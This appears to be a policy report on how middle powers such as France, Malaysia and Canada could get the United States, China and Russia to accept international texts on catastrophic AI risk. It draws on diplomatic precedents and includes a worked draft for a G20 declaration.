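| G20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | No seat | – |
| East Asia Summit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No seat | – | 1 | 6 |
| Global Dialogue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| US-China talks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No seat | – | No seat | – |

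The first four forums each have 5 points before the agenda score, because their strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out. Their order therefore depends on how much the sponsor can do in each one. The scores are rough judgements and a single point can change the order, so a sponsor should fill in the table for itself.

France should start with the Council, where it can call a meeting in any month. It could request a briefing in spring 2027 and ask the United States and China how their incident channel works and whether they would warn a third country. Both could answer without accepting a text. France could take any useful answer to the G20 in Manchester, where it has a seat but Britain runs the agenda. Britain would score 2 for agenda in both forums and could reasonably begin with the G20.

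The Global Dialogue and the East Asia Summit suit Malaysia about equally well, so its choice depends on its main aim. If it wants to reach as many governments as possible, it should prepare for the Global Dialogue in May. If it wants American, Chinese and Russian officials to practise handling an AI incident together, the East Asia Summit is better, because its members have already run a disaster exercise and Malaysia has co-hosted workshops there with Australia. Malaysia also helped to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network while chairing ASEAN in 2025, which gives it a good reason to approach Singapore. Vietnam might choose differently, because it will host APEC in 2027 and control the agenda there.

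The choice of forum can depend more on the specific danger than on the totals. A sponsor worried only about AI in nuclear command should give Russia's presence far more weight and try the five nuclear-weapon states first. One worried about a model escaping from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou might accept Russia's absence and focus on persuading the United States and China to finish setting up their channel. Neither France nor Malaysia takes part in those talks, but either can ask both governments, in any forum where it meets them, who will answer calls on the channel.

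## Writing a text that all three governments can accept

Any government can publicly ask who will answer calls on the US-China incident channel, but putting the answer in an agreed text requires the consent of the United States, China and Russia. The best guide to what they will accept is their record of signing or rejecting texts on other dangers.

### Four agreements

On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540 by 15 votes to 0. Investigators had recently exposed a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Under the resolution, states may not help any "non-State actor" to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass laws to prevent it. The drafters defined a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, so these duties did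 not apply to governments' own arsenals. The United States also dropped the word "interdict", meaning to intercept suspect shipments, after China objected. The Council created a committee to collect reports from states but gave it no inspectors.

The five recognised nuclear powers had to agree to much less when they stated on 3 January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used nearly the same words in 1985, so no government had to accept a new idea. The leaders added that nuclear weapons should deter aggression and prevent war, which let each country keep its existing forces and doctrine.

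In November 2022 G20 leaders met in Bali, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine and after it had repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons. They agreed that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The sentence named no country, so Russia could accept it without admitting that it had threatened anyone. Less than two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had spoken publicly against nuclear threats when the German chancellor visited Beijing, so China would probably not have supported Russia if it had tried to block the sentence.

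When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, they needed only each other's consent. Donald Trump now seems to accept something similar. After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

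Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is weaker, because an officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved" without much control. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two governments have not explained how the understanding will work. A sponsor should therefore quote the 2024 sentence, whose wording is on record, and cite Bessent as evidence that the present administration does not reject the idea.

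### Two Russian vetoes

Ireland and Niger put a draft resolution on climate change and security to the Council on 13 December 2021. More than a hundred states co-sponsored it, and twelve Council members voted for it. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The sponsors wanted the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, argued that this would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India wanted the subject to stay in the UN's climate talks, where every country has a seat.

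Russia cast the second veto on 24 April 2024, after American officials said it was developing a nuclear device to put into orbit, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan had proposed a resolution on nuclear weapons in space. Thirteen members supported it and China abstained. A 1967 treaty, to which the United States, Russia and China all belong, already forbids states to place such weapons in orbit. The new draft also urged them not to *develop* weapons designed for that purpose, which would have applied to the programme Russia was accused of running. Russia and China had proposed an amendment against weapons of any kind in space, but it failed with seven votes for and seven against.

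| Text | Outcome | Shared enemy or accident | Limit on a state's own programme | New body or task | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Adopted 15–0 | Terrorists and smugglers | No | Council committee | States report on themselves |
| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | Agreed | Nuclear war | No | No | No |
| G20 in Bali, 2022 | Agreed by consensus | Nuclear war | Only on threats and use | No | No |
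| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Agreed by two | A machine starting a nuclear war | Only on a step neither planned | No | No |
| Climate and security, 2021 | 12–2–1, vetoed | None that all accepted | No | New task for the Secretary-General | No |
| Weapons in space, 2024 | 13–1–1, vetoed | None, since it was aimed at one state | Yes | No | No |

Each agreement addressed a danger from which no signatory expected to gain, such as terrorism or accidental war. None restricted a weapons programme that a signatory wanted to continue, and none let foreigners check compliance. Governments also avoided creating new bodies, except for the resolution 1540 committee, which the Council's own members controlled.

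A text with these features can still fail. The climate draft limited nobody's weapons and had no inspectors, but it failed because Russia and India did not want the Council to take on the subject permanently. A sponsor asking the Council for a yearly report on AI could meet the same objection. According to the Stimson Center, Russia was still calling the Council's AI work duplicative in September 2025.

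Six texts are too few to prove a rule. Russia cast both vetoes, so the vetoes are weak evidence of what the United States or China would object to, and the agreement between Biden and Xi did not involve Russia. Both failures were in the Council, whereas three of the four successes were political statements made elsewhere. The successes may also have passed because they committed governments to little, in which case a new text with the same features may be just as ineffective.

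### Seven requests, from easiest to hardest

| Request | Likeliest objector | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence recognising the risk | United States | Others could quote it to justify international regulation |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Russia | It wants the nuclear powers to discuss the matter first |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists | China | It could justify limits on exports and on openly published models |
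| Incident notification and hotlines | Whichever state hosts the company at fault | Early warning may expose secrets or invite blame |
| Shared testing methods | China, or the United States if the UN is in charge | Whoever writes the tests may shape the market |
| Agreed prohibitions | United States, and Russia on weapons | They would restrict companies or armed forces |
| Verified limits | All three | Inspectors would see their most valuable technology |

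The order is a judgement based on the precedents and on what the three governments have said about AI. Rewording a request can move it up or down a place or two.

#### Recognising the risk

In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said his government would watch the technology closely. A sentence stating that AI could cause catastrophic harm would not create such a scheme, but American officials may fear that someone will use it to propose one. They are more likely to accept a sentence about terrorists using AI to cause that harm than one about harm from the technology itself.

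#### Human control of nuclear decisions

The reasons nuclear powers gave for rejecting the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command can help with drafting. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for the Singapore institute RSIS, report that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had done so. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry and uneven commitments.

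A sponsor can respond to each objection. It can take the sentence to the five nuclear powers first, which would test whether Russia's complaint about the order of discussion was sincere. It can also add that officers may use AI to help check warning data, provided that a human decides whether to launch. Narrowing the sentence would bring it closer to a promise that four of the five have already made.

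#### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

This request could be made under Resolution 1540, which already requires states to control "related materials". The term includes technology on a government's own control list if someone could use it to make weapons of mass destruction. A government therefore needs no new treaty to list an AI model that gives real help in making a pathogen. The committee that oversees the resolution is due for a comprehensive review after November 2027, and a sponsor could ask it to consider AI then.

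Greminger thought in August that China and the United States seemed to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors. Beijing may still distrust the words "dangerous capabilities". AsiaOne reported that Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them, so a Chinese diplomat could reasonably suspect that the sentence was written to restrict Chinese products. The sponsor can reduce this suspicion by naming an act, such as making a biological weapon, and not describing the models.

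#### Notification and hotlines

Agreements on nuclear accidents are a better model for this text than agreements on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" if a nuclear accident may send radiation across its borders. All three powers are parties to it. The convention requires speed without setting a deadline in hours, and it applies to an event that nobody wants.

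An AI break-in is harder to define than a release of radiation, which can be measured. Officials may disagree about whether an intruding program was an escaped commercial agent or a spy's tool, and the government concerned may prefer not to say. Washington would be reluctant to share details of a Californian company's mistake, as Beijing would be if the company were in Hangzhou. The request is realistic if governments first agree on whom to call and leave the list of reportable incidents for later.

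#### Shared testing methods

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He repeated much of this in the Security Council on 24 November and called for common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

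Testing and verification belong in separate requests. Two governments can agree on how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, then each test its own companies' models and keep the results private. Verification would require one of them to show results to the other. Guterres also wanted independent oversight of his framework, which makes the framework much harder for Washington to accept than testing methods alone. Biological tests are also difficult because a detailed list of questions that a dangerous model can answer would itself help an attacker.

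#### Prohibitions and verified limits

The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to agree on prohibitions, even after a decade of preparation. Euronews reported that Russia was still delaying rules in November 2026 (*Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms*, 2026), and EconoTimes reported that the Geneva conference ended without a clear mandate to negotiate binding ones (*U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026).

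Verified limits on frontier AI would need inspectors or monitoring devices in data centres, which all three powers have reasons to refuse. Rivals have accepted verified limits before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch, but this took years of bilateral bargaining over weapons that inspectors could count. A sponsor should ask experts to study verification, but should not make it a condition of a first agreement.

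### The campaign for red lines

The best-known appeal to skip the easier requests is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which scientists, former politicians and campaign groups launched at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

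The signatories come from both sides of the US-China rivalry and include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese developer Z.ai. A sponsor can use the list to show that both sides share the concern. However, none of the signatories can commit a government.

The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse a particular set. Some would restrict how people use AI, and could prohibit handing nuclear launch authority to AI or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others would restrict what AI systems do themselves, and could prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Leaving the list open made it easier to collect signatures, but it left governments with nothing specific to accept or reject.

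Chinese and Western scientists had tried to be more precise in an earlier text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of dialogues. They put the burden on developers to show, through tests or mathematical guarantees, that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A national regulator could adopt either idea more easily than the G20 could negotiate it.

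Twenty-five days before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for, and they will almost certainly miss the date. Some senior UN officials support the campaign's goal. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But in November Guterres, the head of the UN, asked countries to develop a framework within another year, which is later than the campaign's deadline, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

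The campaigners describe red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, but only some of their examples fit that description. The three powers could probably all promise to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but enforcement is one of the last things they would accept. The campaign would have a better chance if it separated prohibitions from enforcement and asked in 2027 for one or two prohibitions that governments could announce on their own.

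### A worked example

Suppose Canada wants a paragraph on catastrophic AI risk in the declaration of the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The two drafts below are the author's illustrations, and no government has proposed them. The first contains everything Canada would like:

> We recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of human control. We will prevent terrorists from using it to build biological weapons and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons systems. Each of us will notify other affected states within 24 hours of any serious AI incident. We will not release models that fail agreed safety tests, and we invite the UN scientific panel to verify compliance and report to us each year.

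China would probably accept the sentence "Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of human control," since it signed the Bletchley declaration and Xi has said AI must remain under human control. The American sherpa may object that "frontier AI" means American companies and that the harm is hypothetical. Canada can keep the word "catastrophic" by using it for the threat from terrorists, and can replace "loss of human control" with the aim of keeping AI under human control. Russia would find it hard to oppose that aim, given its own language on human autonomy.

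All three powers share the purpose of the clause "prevent terrorists from using it to build biological weapons," but no government can guarantee that result. They can, however, keep a promise to "act under national law to prevent" it. Canada should also expect a Russian counter-proposal. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its allegations about American-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Limiting the clause to terrorists gives Russia less reason to reopen that dispute.

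In the clause "Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons systems," the word "systems" covers early warning as well as the launch decision, as it did in the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Canada should replace the clause with the words that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024. A Russian official might still object that the G20 is an economic forum. Canada could then point to the sentence on nuclear weapons that Russia accepted at the G20 summit in Bali.

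A named contact in each government is easier to obtain than a commitment to "notify other affected states within 24 hours." Nobody has defined a serious incident, and companies may need longer than a day to find out what happened. The United States and China would also object to a stricter rule than the one on their own channel, which does not yet have public rules. UN members, including the three powers, have already agreed to a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in 2024, so Canada can ask for AI contacts "through existing channels" without proposing a new body.

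The wording "not release models that fail agreed safety tests" refers to tests that nobody has agreed on. Washington would see it as a veto over its companies' products, and Beijing might see it as a threat to Chinese developers that publish their models openly. Canada could fall back on encouraging developers to assess severe risks, which is close to what Russia told the Council in 2023 and to the voluntary approach in the American executive order of June 2026.

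Canada should delete the clause "Invite the UN scientific panel to verify compliance." The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and the panel has no inspectors and no mandate to judge governments. Canada should delete the clause early, while it can still ask for something in exchange. A review at the next summit would be a sensible request.

China may also want a sentence on helping developing countries with AI. A G20 declaration normally has one elsewhere, so Canada can support that paragraph and keep its own short. The revised version reads:

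> We recognise that terrorists could use AI to cause catastrophic harm, including with biological weapons, and will act under national law to prevent this. We affirm the need to keep AI under human control and to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. We encourage developers to assess severe risks before releasing their most advanced models. By June 2028 each member will name a contact for serious AI incidents, through existing channels. We will review progress at our next summit.

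The leaders no longer state that AI could cause a catastrophe without a malicious user, which was the most important idea in Canada's first sentence. A government could therefore accept the whole paragraph and still believe that loss of control is science fiction. The paragraph also drops the promises about early-warning systems, rapid notification and unsafe models, along with any outside check. Companies could ignore the leaders' encouragement without breaking any rule.

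The remaining text still goes further than anything the G20 has agreed before. The word "catastrophic" would appear next to AI in a leaders' declaration, and human control would be a general aim. The sentence about contacts is probably the most useful, because it includes a date and anyone can check whether a government has named someone. If Canada has to give up one more thing in the final week, it should drop the encouragement to developers and keep that date.

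#### Where to be vague

Diplomats often settle a dispute with a phrase that each side can interpret in its own way. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. In September, the two governments set up an AI dialogue even though they gave it different names.

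This kind of vagueness does little damage in a preamble or a title, but it is dangerous in an instruction that officials must follow during a crisis. If American officials think a "serious incident" means one that causes deaths and Chinese officials think it includes any intrusion into a government network, the Chinese will expect a call that the Americans don't make, and may take the silence for hostility. Canada was right to leave incidents undefined in a paragraph that only names contacts, but those contacts should agree on a definition before anyone relies on them.

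### How to tell whether a text has had any effect

The easiest sign to find is repetition, because a sponsor can search later declarations for the same words and see whether governments have kept, strengthened or dropped them. Even rivals borrow each other's phrases. Russia's AI resolution of November 2026 says that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, Kommersant reported. The American resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 used almost the same words. Washington still opposed the Russian text, so a shared phrase is evidence that an idea has become normal, but not that governments agree on what to do about it.

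Repeating agreed language can also hide a lack of action. In October 2025, five years after leaders adopted statements on epidemics and on women, peace and security, the East Asia Summit chair's statement contained the same call for "more practical activities" on each subject. A 2021 statement on mental health had a better result, according to the same document. Brunei and Australia hosted a second workshop on the subject in November 2024, and officials then developed a joint action plan.

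The difference was that somebody had taken responsibility. Naming an official, host or meeting is therefore a stronger sign that work will continue than repeating a sentence from an earlier text. The UN General Assembly did a simple version of this in its resolution on AI in nuclear command, which put the subject on the agenda of its next session. If a text sets no next meeting and puts nobody in charge of one, its adoption will probably lead to no further work.

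Although funding is harder to trace, it is also harder to fake. Participants at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons disagreed about binding rules but approved estimated costs for 2027, as EconoTimes reported, so meetings should take place that year. The sponsor of an AI text could look for a budget line for an incident office, a grant to help poorer countries test models, or staff whose job descriptions mention the commitment.

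The best evidence that a text worked is a change in what governments do at home. After resolution 1540, many states passed or tightened laws on weapons materials, and nearly all UN members have reported to its committee at least once. Some would have acted without the resolution, so it is useful to compare what a government did with what it had already planned. By this standard, the G20's Bali sentence on nuclear weapons did badly. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and G20 leaders repeated the sentence in New Delhi later that year.

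A prohibition can fail the same test. The red-lines campaign cites a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. But the ban is a recommendation, and China, which accepted it, still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

The first check on Canada's paragraph would come in June 2028. If the United States, China and Russia have each named a contact by then, the next step is to call all three numbers in an exercise. If only the smaller members have named contacts, leaders at the summit in South Korea should hear which governments have not named one.

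### The danger of seeming to act

Critics argue that a weak text is worse than none. A government that has signed a paragraph on AI risk can tell its parliament that it is dealing with the problem, and campaigners may lose the attention they need to win a stronger text. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most serious example, because the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme while other countries assumed the ban had largely solved the problem.

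For the ozone layer, however, a weak text was followed by a strong one. In 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna that mainly promised research and cooperation and set no limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. Two years later they agreed on binding cuts in Montreal. The convention had given them a place to negotiate, but scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and manufacturers had come to expect that they could sell substitutes. The climate convention of 1992 had a similar design, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

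A weak first text therefore seems to help when governments must meet again and new evidence makes refusal harder. New evidence about AI may have that effect, since the break-ins of summer 2026 changed French policy within months. The drafters decide whether the text requires another meeting. A sentence that only welcomes "efforts to ensure safe AI" gives governments credit for work they may not be doing, and a sponsor should prefer no paragraph on AI to one that says only that.

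A sponsor should also refuse a text that is weaker than language the same governments have already accepted, because opponents will quote the newer version. If the Manchester leaders offered only "secure" AI, Canada would do better to recall the 2019 principles, which require AI to be safe, and drop its own paragraph. It could then read the paragraph as a national statement and invite other leaders to join it, which would show who had refused.
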